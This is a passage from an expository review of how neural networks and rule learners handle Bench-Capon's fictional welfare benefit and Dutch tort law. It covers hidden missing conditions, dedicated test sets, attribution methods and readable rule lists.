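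Steging and colleagues tested this with a simplified benefit that has only the age and distance conditions and no noise attributes. Networks with two or three hidden layers, trained on 50,000 type A claims, scored about 99.5 per cent on type A claims and 99 per cent on type B, so they could clearly learn both conditions. Learning the distance condition also makes a much bigger difference to accuracy in the simplified benefit. With only two conditions, a rule that left out distance would approve everyone in the distance group who was of pensionable age, and its type A accuracy would be about 90 per cent. In the full benefit, leaving out distance lowers accuracy by less than a twentieth of a percentage point.

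A condition that prevents few errors has little influence on a network's weights during training. In a type A training set of 2,400 claims, only five or six contradict the rule that leaves out age and distance. A set of 50,000 contains about 117, which is the same proportion, but a network is less likely to fit 117 exceptions by memorising each one. This may be why the larger set helped.

The simplified benefit removed both the noise attributes and four of the conditions, whereas Rijsbosch varied only the noise. Without any noise attributes, his networks scored around 85 per cent on type B claims, about ten points better than before. Irrelevant facts therefore did more harm than Bench-Capon's results suggested, but removing them still left about 15 per cent of these claims misclassified.

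The other usual remedies were not enough either. Adding more nodes to each layer raised the type B score to about 80 per cent at most, and networks with more layers failed to settle on a solution. More type A training data raised the score further, but only to about 90 per cent. These 2021 experiments appear to be the latest reruns of the original test with neural networks. Later work has mostly moved to other domains and other kinds of learner.

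Rijsbosch found the same gap with his childcare benefit. He trained the networks on 28,000 claims and tested them on 2,000, to match the 30,000 that the Dutch tax authority had used for the risk model in its childcare benefits scandal. His best network scored 98.6 per cent when ineligible parents could fail several conditions and 82.9 per cent when they failed only one.

The Dutch tort rule has the same weakness. Imputability is the only unmet condition in just 16 of the 912 cases without a duty to repair, so a rule that left it out would still be right in 98.4 per cent of all possible cases. The networks that Steging and colleagues trained on 500 tort cases scored between 97 and 98 per cent on the full set.

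When grounds for refusal overlap like this, a condition can be legally necessary and still add almost nothing to accuracy. The overlap comes from the form of the rule as well as from the data. A claimant has to meet every condition to qualify but needs to fail only one to be refused, so each additional failure gives a program another chance to reach the right answer. Steging, Bench-Capon and colleagues, describing the data in 2023, remark that looking for a reason to withhold the benefit may be a better approach than confirming that all six conditions hold. An official who works this way can stop at the first failure but still has to know all six conditions, because some claimants will fail only one.

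### Which data do real claims resemble?

A network with missing conditions would make few mistakes if real refusals looked like type A data, at least until the mix of claims changed, but it would wrongly pay many people if the refusals looked like type B data.

Bench-Capon leaned towards type B because someone who isn't married to the patient, has £9,000 in savings and is 40 years old would probably not bother to claim. He found it plausible that claimants understand the conditions well enough to make that judgement, but not certain enough to justify much confidence in a network's reasons when nobody understands the domain.

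Later papers have not settled the question. Rijsbosch attributes to Bench-Capon the opposite view, that real cases would most likely fail several conditions at once, and Steging and colleagues also call type A data more realistic. The 2023 description more cautiously says that dividing the failures equally among the six conditions may not be realistic. None of these papers compares the generated claims with records of real claims.

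The mix of applicants probably differs between benefits. A well-known benefit with a simple age limit will attract few applicants who are decades too young. A new benefit with obscure contribution rules may attract many people who fail on several grounds. The mix can also change over time, for example if an eligibility checker on the office's website discouraged people with hopeless claims.

Real claims could also be a mixture. Suppose one ineligible person in ten fails a single condition and the rest resemble type A claimants. If half the people in the test set are eligible, a rule without age and distance would score about 98 per cent. It would score about 91.5 per cent if half of the ineligible people failed only one condition. A low score could therefore reveal the missing conditions if enough people failed only one, but if few did, the rule's errors would be hard to distinguish from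 ordinary mistakes by officials. If officials had decided one claim in fifty wrongly, even a program with the complete rule would match only 98 per cent of their decisions.

The six conditions are independent of one another, but in real life people who fail one may be more likely to fail another. A claimant who is absent from the UK may have lived abroad for years and missed several years of contributions. If nearly everyone who was absent had also missed too many contributions, a learner could ignore absence and lose almost no accuracy, even if most claimants met all the other conditions.

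Someone could check all this by counting how many conditions each refused claimant had failed, but only if they knew the rule. Accuracy is no substitute for that count. Bench-Capon's networks with one and two hidden layers scored about 99 per cent when he trained and tested them on type A data, and about 98 per cent when he used type B data for both.

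## Testing one condition at a time

A low score on claims with a single failure reveals that a network has missed part of the rule, but not which part. To find out, Steging and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 with three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy in the usual way, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Choose the conditions to examine and, using knowledge of the domain, build a dedicated test set for each.
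3. Score the model on each set and compare its outputs with the right ones.

The first step saves effort, on the assumption that nobody needs to examine the reasons behind a model's decisions if the model is too inaccurate to use. In their later work on the right to a fair trial, Steging and colleagues examined inaccurate models too. The second step needs a person who knows the law. The third uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the method works with any kind of learner.

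Steging and colleagues compare dedicated test sets to unit tests in software. A programmer who writes a payroll system checks the final payslips, but she also runs the overtime calculation by itself on hours whose correct result she already knows. A neural network has no separate age calculation to run, so the tester makes every person in the test set satisfy the other five conditions. Any mistake about age then changes the final decision.

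### Building the age-and-sex set

The set for the pensionable age condition contains 40,000 claimants, 1,000 for each of 40 combinations of age and sex. Ages are multiples of five. The program fills in the other facts so that every claimant meets the other conditions, such as having paid enough contributions and being the patient's spouse. If the ages run from 5 to 100, women qualify at nine of the 20 ages and men at eight. Eligible claimants then make up 17 of the 40 combinations, or 42.5 per cent, which matches the published share. The distance set has the same design, with patient type in place of sex, and half of its claimants are eligible.

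A score on either set means little unless we know what a model could score by ignoring the condition. A model that approves everybody scores 42.5 per cent on the age and sex set and 50 per cent on the distance set, while one that refuses everybody scores 57.5 per cent and 50 per cent.

The ages in the set go up in steps of five years, which also makes the age test coarse. A model that set the limit for women at 56 would make no errors, because nobody in the set is aged 56 to 59. A model that ignored sex and used a limit of 60 for everyone would be wrong only about men aged 60, and would score 97.5 per cent. A set containing only people aged 60 to 64 would test the difference between the sexes better, because the same model would score 50 per cent on it.

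### Age and distance in the welfare benefit

Bench-Capon had used the same idea in 1993, but he drew graphs instead of calculating scores. He varied age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women, with every other condition satisfied, and plotted each network's output. Ideally the line would jump from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and at 65 for men. For the networks with one and two hidden layers, it stayed close to 1 at every age, and sex made no difference. The network with three hidden layers responded to age, but it treated the condition as satisfied at ages that were far too low, and the gap between men and women was 15 years instead of five. When he varied distance, all three networks produced a flat line close to 1.

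The three-layer network was also the least accurate of the three on ordinary claims. Bench-Capon concluded that the most accurate network does not necessarily have the soundest rationale. But he compared only one network of each design, and the repeat experiments, which used 50 of each, don't suggest that a third layer helps. The table gives the average scores from the repeat experiments, in per cent, for networks trained on type A data.

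| Hidden layers | Age and sex, 2,400 training claims | Age and sex, 50,000 | Distance, 2,400 | Distance, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 52.1 | 60.2 | 50.1 | 64.4 |
| Two | 53.2 | 65.0 | 50.1 | 66.5 |
| Three | 50.5 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 64.2 |

With 2,400 training claims, the networks did worse on age and sex than a program that refused everyone. They did about as well as a program that refused only children of 5 and 10, which is slightly better than approving everyone. With 50,000 claims, their scores were close to the 62.5 per cent that a single age limit of 25 would achieve. These scores are averages over many networks, so individual networks may not have used such a limit, but they roughly show how far the networks were from the correct age limits of 60 and 65.

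After training on 2,400 claims, the networks' distance scores differed by only about a tenth of a point. A score of 50 per cent could come from random guessing or from approving everyone, and only the outputs show which. The networks had approved everyone, as in 1993. The third step of the method is therefore to check outputs as well as accuracy.

The scores can also be used to estimate how much the networks missed besides age and distance. Nearly all their errors must have been wrongful approvals, because a network that is 99.8 per cent accurate on type A claims can't refuse more than 0.4 per cent of the eligible people. The networks trained on 50,000 claims therefore approved 61 to 69 per cent of the people who failed only on age, and 67 to 72 per cent of those who failed only on distance. These two groups account for only about 11 of the 16 to 19 points the networks lost on type B claims.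 More than a third of the errors must have come from the other four conditions, for which Steging and colleagues built no dedicated sets.

In the simplified benefit, which has only age and distance conditions, networks trained on type A data scored between 99.7 and 99.9 per cent on age and sex. A single age limit of 60 could not produce scores that high, so the networks had also learned that the limit differs for men and women. They scored about 98 per cent on distance. The distance test set uses five-mile steps, and misclassifying a single combination, such as in-patients' spouses who live exactly 50 miles away, would lower the score by about two points, which may explain the whole shortfall.

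### Unlawfulness and imputability in tort law

For Dutch tort law, Steging and colleagues built separate test sets for two of the five conditions, unlawfulness and imputability. Networks trained on 5,000 cases that covered every possible combination of facts scored 100 per cent on both sets if they had one or two hidden layers, and at least 99.5 per cent if they had three. This is weak evidence that the networks had learned the conditions, because every test case had also been a training case, and the researchers themselves note that a lookup table would suffice.

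The harder test was to train on only 500 cases. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Dedicated set | Always answering "duty" | One hidden layer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawfulness (168 cases) | 66.7 | 92.8 | 95.7 | 93.0 |
| Imputability (128 cases) | 87.5 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 91.5 |

The scores in both rows are less impressive when compared with the first column. On imputability, a network could score 87.5 per cent without using any information about whether the act was imputable, so whatever most networks had learned added only about four points.

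The study also reports the average output of the three-layer networks, and here its figures contradict one another. When there is a duty to repair, the average output is correctly 1. When there is no duty, the output should be 0, but the published average is 0.018 for lawful acts and 0.875 for acts that are not imputable. Steging and colleagues interpret the second figure as meaning that the networks wrongly impose liability in 87.5 per cent of cases where the act is not imputable.

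Neither published average is consistent with the accuracies. On unlawfulness, an accuracy of 92.96 per cent over 168 cases means about 12 errors. The networks were right whenever there was a duty, so all 12 errors must be among the 56 cases without one. Each error is an output above 0.5, so the average over those 56 cases must be at least 12 × 0.5 / 56, or about 0.11, which is six times the published figure. On imputability, an accuracy of 91.45 per cent over 128 cases means about 11 errors, all among the 16 cases without a duty. Even if the output were 1 in those 11 cases and just under 0.5 in the other five, the average would be only about 0.84, which is below the published figure.

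The averages probably come from a single network. The fraction 14/16 is exactly 0.875, and 1/56 rounds to 0.018, so one network that got 14 of the 16 cases wrong and one of the 56 wrong would produce both figures. The accuracies are more reliable, because they cover 50 networks of each design and come with standard deviations. They imply the following error rates:

| Cases in which networks wrongly imposed a duty | One hidden layer | Two | Three |
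|---|---|---|---|
| Act was lawful | 22% | 13% | 21% |
| Act was not imputable | 70% | 45% | 68% |

The conclusion that the networks largely ignored imputability still holds for two of the three designs, but the two-layer networks got slightly more than half of the imputability cases right. The networks also did much worse on unlawfulness than we would expect from an average output of 0.018.

The networks may have learned imputability even less well than these rates imply. A typical network had probably seen about four of the 16 cases during training. The one-layer and three-layer networks classified about five of the 16 correctly, and they could have memorised most of those five. On unlawfulness, they had seen about 15 of the 56 cases and classified about 44 correctly, which takes some generalisation.

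In a 2022 talk, Steging used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is harder to inflate than accuracy. It is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance, however unbalanced the test set. He reported a coefficient of 0.26 for imputability, next to the accuracy of 91.45 per cent. The 0.26 doesn't fit that accuracy either, because a network that was 91.45 per cent accurate and never missed a real duty would have a coefficient of about 0.54. Both coefficients are far below what an accuracy above 90 per cent suggests, and the group's later work reports the coefficient instead of accuracy.

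### Looking at which facts matter

Dedicated tests take some work to design, and it would be easier to identify directly the facts a network relies on. Bench-Capon tried this by training an inverted network on the claims, with the outcome as the input and the 64 facts as the outputs. An output near 0.5 meant that the fact had no apparent connection with entitlement, and an output near 0 or 1 meant a strong one.

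| Fact | Output | Fact | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.995 | Contribution, year 3 | 0.797 |
| Absent | 0.016 | Age | 0.779 |
| Contribution, year 5 | 0.920 | Noise attribute 8 | 0.776 |
| Capital | 0.118 | Noise attribute 16 | 0.720 |
| Contribution, year 1 | 0.875 | Sex (male = 1) | 0.354 |
| Contribution, year 4 | 0.819 | Distance | 0.56 |
| Contribution, year 2 | 0.809 | In-patient status | 0.409 |

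Ten of the twelve relevant facts appear among the top twelve, which Bench-Capon found relatively encouraging. But two noise attributes rank above sex, and distance and in-patient status are missing. Neither of the missing facts is informative without the other, so neither could be expected to rank highly. Steging and colleagues point out that even a perfect inverted network would give each a value close to 0.5.

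A more basic problem is that the inverted network describes the claims, not the network that decides them. Eligible people have paid contributions in four or five of the last five years. If the six possible patterns are equally common, the contribution for any given year is paid in five cases out of six, or 0.83, and the inverted network's five contribution outputs average 0.84. It had apparently learned what a typical eligible claimant looks like. Such a claimant is old, so the output for age is high, at 0.779, even though two of the three original networks did not use age at all.

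Newer methods examine the trained network itself. LIME takes one case, makes many slightly altered copies, and fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs on those copies. The weights indicate which facts mattered for that case. Steging and colleagues recall LIME's best-known success, revealing that an image classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It treats the facts as players and divides among them the difference between the network's output for one case and its average output. Averaging the size of these shares over many cases gives a ranking of the facts.

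In their 2021 JURIX conference study, Steging and colleagues applied both methods to their welfare-benefit networks, using 500 type A claims for SHAP. One example is the 84-year-old woman with one unpaid contribution year. The network trained on 50,000 type A claims correctly approved her claim, and the explanations were sensible. Her unpaid year counted against her, and her sex had little influence, as it should at 84.

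SHAP showed that networks trained on 2,400 type A claims had learned faulty reasons. Sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential facts, and distance had no more influence than the noise attributes. With 50,000 training claims, SHAP no longer revealed the fault. Patient type and distance now had a high influence, the noise attributes had little, and the low ranking of sex was reasonable because it rarely matters. These charts suggested that the network had sound reasons, but networks of this design scored only 60 per cent on the age-and-sex set and 64 per cent on the distance set.

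SHAP correctly identified age and distance as features these networks used, but a ranking by influence doesn't show whether the age limit is 25 or 60, or whether distance counts in the right direction for each type of patient. The choice of claims may also have hidden the fault. Of 500 type A claims, only about two would belong to someone who fails only one condition, so the averages mostly describe cases in which a missing condition makes no difference.

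According to *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), all the main families of attribution methods can mask interactions between facts. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) adds that an interaction may exist in the process that produced the data but not in the fitted model, or the other way round. Its benchmark therefore also runs each explanation method on the true function, so that any error must come from the method and not from imperfect learning. It would be useful to run the same control for the welfare benefit by applying SHAP to the six conditions themselves. This would show what its chart looks like when the reasons are certainly right, and how much it differs from the chart of a network with the wrong age limit.

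One advantage of attribution over dedicated tests is that the user doesn't need to know the rule. If a noise attribute or the snow behind a husky turns out to influence the model, common sense may be enough to recognise the problem. Attribution is best at finding facts that a model should not use or has overlooked, while a dedicated test can establish whether the model uses a fact correctly.

### What the tester has to know

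Dedicated tests can't reveal a condition that nobody has thought of. Bench-Capon wrote that without prior knowledge of the domain, there would be "no way of telling" that the networks had found only some of the conditions. He saw even the effect of sex only because he knew to look for it in combination with age.

A tester who knows the whole rule has little reason to train a network. Steging and colleagues concede that in that case, a program that applies the rule directly would be more accurate and easier to explain. The method is more useful when the tester knows only some of the conditions. Steging gave the advice "Test what you do know" for domains without a clear structure.

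Past decisions can resolve the apparent conflict between this and the design of the test sets, which requires the tester to satisfy every other condition. An official who knows only the benefit's age limit can take claimants whom the office rightly approved, who must therefore meet all the conditions, and change their ages to 40. A model that still approves them has not learned the age condition. A tester would have to be more careful in tort law, because violation of a statutory duty appears in two conditions, and changing it to test one could also affect the other.

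A network that passes the test for one condition, such as age, may still fail on another, such as contributions, or on values outside the test set. The dedicated sets are also designed to find missing conditions, so they are less suited to finding extra ones. If a network had learned to refuse people with a high value on some noise attribute, the results on every dedicated set would include scattered wrongful refusals, with nothing to indicate their cause. There would be no such refusals if the tester had given everyone in the set the same low value for that attribute.

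## Which conditions rule learners find in the welfare-benefit cases

An extra condition that would be hard to trace in a neural network is easy to spot in a readable list of if-then rules. Researchers have run several rule learners on the welfare-benefit cases and published the learned rules, so we can compare them with the law line by line. None of the learners recovered all six conditions, and most missed the same ones.

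### CN2's six rules

Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, set out to produce short rules that people could understand, from data that might contain errors. They therefore allowed their program, CN2, to leave some training cases unexplained. To learn when to refuse a claim, it works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a rule that has no requirements and so refuses everybody.
2. Make every version of it with one requirement added, such as "is absent from the UK", and score each version on the training claims.
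3. Keep the best few versions, extend each of them in every possible way, and score the results. Repeat until nothing is left to extend. This is a beam search, which follows several promising rules at once instead of only the best one.
4. Add the best rule found along the way to the list, provided its success is unlikely to be chance.
5. Remove the ineligible claimants whom the rule covers and search again, until no acceptable rule remains.

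Možina and colleagues used a later version of CN2 that scores a refusal rule by estimating how often it would be right about new claimants:

```
score = (r + m × p) / (n + m)
```

Here n is the number of training claimants the rule covers, r is how many of them are ineligible, p is the share of ineligible people in the training data, and m is 2. With p at one half, a rule that covers two ineligible people and nobody else scores 0.75, while one that covers 200 scores 0.995, so the formula favours rules that cover many people.

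They trained the program on 70 per cent of 2,400 type A claims and kept the rest for testing. Its six rules refused anyone who:

1. has more than £2,900 in capital
2. is 59 or younger
3. is absent from the UK
4. is not the patient's spouse
5. missed the contributions for both year 2 and year 4
6. is older than 89

These rules correctly classified 99 per cent of both the training claims and the test claims. A complete list would have 17 rules: ten for the pairs of missed years, two for age, two for distance, and one each for marriage, absence and capital. (Možina and colleagues count 16, apparently by mistake.) CN2 found five of the 17 and added one that has no basis in the law.

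Bench-Capon's arithmetic gave 99.0 per cent for a program that had learned four conditions and nothing else. CN2's output is very nearly that program.

The fifth step of the procedure explains why it stopped there. The training set contained about 840 ineligible people. If each had an even chance of failing each condition other than the one assigned to them, the rules for capital, age, absence and marriage would cover all but about 17, leaving only those people as evidence for ten contribution rules and two distance rules. Možina and colleagues required a rule to cover at least two people, so several of the missing rules may have covered too few to qualify.

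The rule about people over 89 must have had some basis in the data. CN2 keeps all eligible people in the data while it learns rules for refusal, so they count against any rule that would refuse them. If eligible claimants' ages had been spread evenly up to 100, more than a quarter of them would have been over 89, and the rule would have scored badly. The generating program probably gave no eligible person an age above 89.

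The capital limit suggests something similar. If eligible people had amounts spread evenly up to £3,000, a limit of £2,900 would wrongly refuse one in 30 of them and lower accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Yet an enhanced version of CN2 that kept this limit made only one mistake in 720 test claims. Both £2,900 and 89 seem to mark where the eligible claimants' values happened to end. If so, test claims from the same generator could not have revealed either error. But anyone who knows that pensions don't stop at 89 would question the sixth rule.

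### Rules that stronger rules override

Lawyers often state a general rule first and then its exceptions. In *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain*, Johnston and Governatori (2003) wanted a program to learn such rules, which are called defeasible because stronger rules can override them. In their example from criminal law, a defendant is innocent by default, evidence of guilt overrides the default, and an alibi overrides the evidence.

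HeRO is designed to look for the smallest set of rules that fits the cases, because its designers held that a small set generalises better and is easier for an expert to check. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general, so HeRO finds a good approximation instead. It starts with no rules, and at each step it tests possible new rules at every level of strength. It calculates the gain from each, which is the number of wrong decisions the rule would correct minus the number of right decisions it would spoil. It then adds the rule with the largest gain and repeats the search until no rule brings an improvement.

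To save time, HeRO drops some rules before trying all their extensions. Adding requirements to a rule can stop it from making right decisions wrong, but can't increase the number of wrong decisions it corrects. That number is therefore an upper limit on the gain from any extension of the rule. If it is no higher than the best gain so far, HeRO drops the rule.

HeRO can't handle numbers, so the researchers first converted age, capital and distance into yes-or-no facts, with cut-offs chosen from their knowledge of the benefit. On the original welfare data it produced this list, from the weakest rule to the strongest:

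```
always                             → grant
short distance and in-patient      → refuse
not the spouse                     → refuse
absent                             → refuse
under 60                           → refuse
capital over 3,000                 → refuse
```

The list scored 99.8 per cent. With a setting that breaks ties between equally good rules in favour of refusal, HeRO produced an even shorter list with the same accuracy. The shorter list refuses by default, grants the benefit to a spouse who is not absent, is at least 60 and is within the capital limit, and then applies the distance rule as an exception.

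The two lists give the same answers when every fact is known, so the accuracy figures could not have shown the difference between them. But if a fact is missing, such as whether the claimant is married to the patient, the first list grants the benefit and the second refuses it. In a benefit office, the choice of list would determine who has the burden of proof, and here that choice depended on the tie-breaking setting.

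Neither list contains a contribution rule. Both contain a distance rule that contradicts the specification, which requires an in-patient's spouse to live *near* the hospital. About half of all eligible claimants are in-patients' spouses who live near the hospital. A program that refused them would get about a quarter of all claims wrong, so the printed rule can't be the one that scored 99.8 per cent.

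Možina and colleagues reprint the rule in a different form, which refuses an out-patient's spouse who lives far away, but those people are eligible too. In either version, reversing one of the two facts gives a correct half of the distance condition. The most likely explanation is a mislabelled fact. Johnston and Governatori prepared their data in the same way as an earlier study that recorded whether the claimant lived *far* from the hospital, and they may have given that column the wrong name. Their paper contains at least one other mistake, since it lists the capital limit as £30,000 but prints a learned rule with 3,000.

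HeRO scored 82 per cent on single-failure claims, compared with 77 per cent for the best of Bench-Capon's networks. If half of those claimants were eligible, the printed rules should have scored about 87 per cent, losing about eight points on the contributions condition and four on half of the distance condition. Johnston and Governatori don't say what mix of cases the set contained or whether they retrained the program for it, so the five-point gap between the expected and actual scores remains unexplained.

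They attribute the missing contribution rule to limited computing power. Once the list of rules is almost complete, every possible gain is small, so HeRO can discard few candidate rules early and its search runs out of memory. They suggest that a person could add an m-of-n rule by hand where one seems likely, "when HeRO gives poor results". But HeRO scored 99.8 per cent on the original data, so nobody would have had reason to look for a missing rule without the other set of claims Bench-Capon made, in which each claim fails only one condition.

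### Association rules

*An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain* (Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng, 2000), the earlier study, applied association rules to the welfare-benefit cases. Supermarkets use these rules to find out which products customers buy together. A program counts how often a combination of items occurs (its support) and how often a further item accompanies that combination (the rule's confidence). In the welfare-benefit cases, the items are facts about a claimant, and the further item is "qualified" or "not qualified".

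The task was easier than CN2's because the researchers removed the noise attributes and converted the numbers into yes-or-no facts, using cut-offs they knew to be significant. They had 1,200 claims, half of them eligible, and kept rules with a support of at least 0.75 per cent (nine claims) and a confidence of at least 75 per cent.

Only two reasons for refusal reached 100 per cent confidence. All 91 claimants under 60 were ineligible, and so were all 46 who lived far from an in-patient spouse. The program could not find "not the spouse" as a reason, because it only connects facts that are present, and not being the patient's spouse was recorded in the data as the absence of a fact. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that giving each fact two entries, one for when it is true and one for when it is false, would solve this.

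They had also deliberately set one age band slightly wrong, at 60 to 65, although men of exactly 65 qualify. The program reported several rules that refused men in this band, with confidences of about 76 per cent. One of these rules was based on 13 men, ten of whom were ineligible. Looking up the other three showed that they were aged exactly 65, which revealed the true limit. Only this learner gave any sign of the difference between men and women, although it had help from people who already knew which ages mattered.

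Five rules for approval had 100 per cent confidence, and Bench-Capon and colleagues call them all valid. But the one with the most support, which covers certain women aged 60 to 65, omits both distance and patient type. It was right about all 25 women it covered because none of them happened to fail the distance condition. It would wrongly approve a woman with the same record who lived too far from an in-patient to be entitled to the benefit.

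### Programs that argue from past cases

Association rules can also supply the arguments in a debate between two programs. In *PADUA* (Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen, 2009), each program has a different office's past decisions. One program proposes a rule drawn from its own cases, for example that people who paid nothing in year 5 are usually refused. The other can reply that this claimant has another feature that makes refusal less likely, or propose a rule for the opposite outcome. The debate ends when one side has no valid reply left.

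They tested it on a different fictional benefit, a housing allowance for retired people, so its results can't be compared directly with CN2's. But the allowance also has an m-of-n condition (contributions in at least three of the last five years), which caused similar trouble.

One claimant had paid in years 3, 4 and 6. Year 6 didn't count, so he had missed three of the five years and should have been refused. The program arguing for refusal eventually cited those three years, in a rule with 95.31 per cent confidence. After 30 moves it still lost to a rule with 96.82 per cent confidence that included only one contribution year. Wardeh and colleagues then made the programs debate the contribution record separately first and carry the result into the main debate, where they reached the right decision. This improvement required a person to know that the separate years belonged to a single question.

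The problem did not show in PADUA's overall accuracy. It classified about 93 or 96 per cent of claims correctly, depending on which office's program argued for the benefit, even though a third of the past decisions were wrong. Two decision-tree programs scored 91 and 96 per cent. Three other programs that classify claims with association rules scored about 64 per cent, slightly less accurate than the original decisions.

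The most recent of these experiments used Bench-Capon's benefit again. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Learning Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, treat past cases as arguments that can attack one another. A case attacks a more general case that had the opposite outcome. The method ignores past cases with features a new claimant doesn't share, and gives the claimant the default outcome unless an attack on that outcome succeeds.

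The argumentation method needs yes-or-no features, which the researchers took from a decision tree. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is capital at most £3,005?", where each answer leads to another test or to a decision. On the published type A file, the tree scored 99.6 per cent and the method's two versions scored 99.5 and 99.6.

The tree was too small to have learned the rule. It had 11 nodes (five tests and six endpoints) in each of the five training runs. But each of the twelve relevant facts can change the outcome of some claim, so a correct tree must test all twelve, which takes at least 25 nodes.

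The *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, a longer version of the study, gives an example of how the method justifies a decision. The claimant is 61, married to the patient, not absent, has £2,000, and did not pay the contribution for year 5. The default is to approve. The refusal of an absent 84-year-old with £7,050 counts against the default, but a 78-year-old who was neither absent nor over the capital limit was approved. Two refusals count against that approval, one of a 19-year-old and one of someone who was not the patient's spouse, but neither resembles the claimant in the relevant respect, so the approval stands.

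Each step of this explanation is easy to follow, but it omits sex, distance and the other four contribution years. If the claimant is a man, he is four years too young. Even the year 5 contribution can have had little influence on the decisions, because refusing everyone who missed that year would turn away about a sixth of the eligible people and reduce accuracy to about 92 per cent. A rule with only a minimum age of 60 for everyone and the marriage, absence and capital conditions should score about 99.5 per cent on type A claims.

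### What each learner found

The table compares the learners on Bench-Capon's benefit. For association rules, it counts only reasons for refusal. The decision-tree column uses the printed example, and the last column uses neural networks trained on 2,400 type A claims. An asterisk means that the researchers supplied the cut-off.

| | CN2 | HeRO | Association rules | Decision tree | Neural networks |
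|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit of 60 | yes, plus a false limit of 89 | yes* | yes* | yes | barely |
| Higher limit for men | no | no | partly* | no | no |
| Contributions | 1 pair of years out of 10 | no | no | 1 year, with little effect | partly |
| Spouse | yes | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Absence | yes | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Capital | yes, at £2,900 | yes* | no | yes, at £3,005 | partly |
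| Distance | no | one half* | one half* | no | almost none |

CN2, HeRO and the decision tree mostly learned a condition exactly or not at all, while the networks partly learned nearly every condition. This gives the rule learners an advantage when people fail a single condition. By the earlier calculation, CN2's five sound rules would score about 86 per cent on type B claims, whereas networks trained on the same type of data scored 71 to 77 per cent.

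Because all five contribution years ranked highly in Bench-Capon's analysis of which facts mattered, Možina and colleagues conclude that the networks did better on contributions. They may well be right, but that ranking came from the inverted network, so it isn't good evidence of how the networks made decisions.

In 2021 Steging and colleagues observed that none of the earlier experiments had extracted all six conditions, and the 2023 study didn't extract them all either. The table includes no current inductive logic programming system because no published run of one on this benefit has been found. Such a system might do better on the contributions condition, because a designer can include counting in its background knowledge.

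### Why the same conditions go missing

A learner that can't count needs ten refusal rules for the contribution condition, one for each pair of missed years, but four of them can cover 20 of the 26 ways to fail it. Suppose the learner has the rules for years 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5. Anybody who missed three or more years must have missed both of years 1 and 2 or at least two of years 3, 4 and 5, so these four rules refuse all of them. Each of the other six rules covers only one more way to fail, and in type A data most of the people who failed in that way also failed another condition.

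Možina and colleagues suggest adding the number of years paid to the data as a new fact, which would make the condition a simple threshold, like the one for capital. But whoever prepares the data has to suspect that the years should be added together, just as somebody had to tell the debating programs to treat them as one question. This is easy to guess when five facts are labelled "contribution". It would be harder when deciding whether a couple count as married, where the factors might be a shared address, a joint bank account and the length of the relationship.

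To find a distance rule, CN2 has to keep "in-patient" or "lives far away" among its best few candidates after the first step, although neither is useful without the other. Some of the 52 noise attributes will look better by chance. HeRO scores an unfinished rule by how well it might perform once extended, so a rule that refuses all in-patients' spouses can be kept after the first step even though it performs very badly on its own. This may be how HeRO found half of the condition without help.

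The data that Možina and colleagues used contained no man who failed only because of the higher age limit, which is not unusual. A type A set of 2,400 claims contains about eight men aged 60 to 64 in the group that has to fail on age. If each has an even chance of failing each of the other five conditions, only one in 32 will fail on age alone, so a set of this size has a 78 per cent chance of containing no such man. "Refuse men under 65" was true of the claims Možina and colleagues used, but it was redundant because CN2's other rules could account for the same refusals.

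A program that mines association rules keeps the cases it has already explained and lists every regularity that is frequent and reliable enough, including redundant ones. This probably helped it pick out the men in their early sixties, but it also makes the list long and repetitive. Twelve of its fourteen reasons for refusal were different descriptions of those same few men.

### How much it helps that people can read the rules

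HeRO's rules omit the contributions condition, the most selective of the six original conditions. Johnston and Governatori overlook this when they write that the rules correspond very closely to the originals, but their claim that a law worker without technical training could easily understand the rules is fair.

Reading a learned rule set is a good way to find errors in the rules it contains. A reader needs no special knowledge to question a rule that takes a benefit away from pensioners when they turn 90. If a network had learned the same rule, someone would have to test it on claimants aged 90 or over to find out, and a tester checking the age limits of 60 and 65 might well stop at 80. Readers can also notice suspicious numbers, such as a capital limit of £2,900, and correct them without retraining.

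A missing rule is harder to notice. Nothing in CN2's list suggests that distance matters, and someone who didn't know the law could easily take the six rules for the whole of it. Only a reader who already knows about the distance condition would notice that it is missing. Dedicated tests have the same limitation, and building a test set takes some work, while checking a list for any mention of distance takes seconds. It would also help to print the facts that the rules never use. An official might not think of distance unprompted, but could see it among the unused facts and wonder why.

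CN2's errors would also rarely come to light in practice. Apart from the age limit of 89, its rules refused people for good reasons, and anyone refused could have been told which requirement they had failed. Its other mistakes were wrongful approvals. People who get money they aren't entitled to have little reason to appeal, so complaints would not reveal the missing conditions.

Readable rule sets have to be short, so conditions that add little accuracy tend to be left out. Možina and colleagues weren't surprised that every method left something out, since all of them favour short descriptions in some way. How much accuracy is lost depends on the data. When Johnston and Governatori limited HeRO to eight rules instead of 16 on a set of 125 Japanese credit applications, its accuracy fell from 97 to 90 per cent. CN2 left out 12 of the 17 welfare rules and lost about one percentage point.

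Paulino-Passos and Toni treat a model's size as a proxy for how easy it is to interpret, and cite as an advantage that their method needs only five to eight past cases on average, while the tree needs 11 nodes. If two models contain the same conditions, the smaller one is probably the better explanation. But the tree was missing conditions. It was less than half the size a correct tree would need, and making it easier to read could not add what was missing.

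## Correcting a learner that has the wrong reasons

A learner tends to leave out conditions that add little accuracy, so one remedy is to train it on cases in which each condition decides some of the outcomes. Another is to keep the same cases and tell the learner the reasons behind a few of them. Researchers have tried both on the welfare benefit.

### Retraining on claims with a single failure

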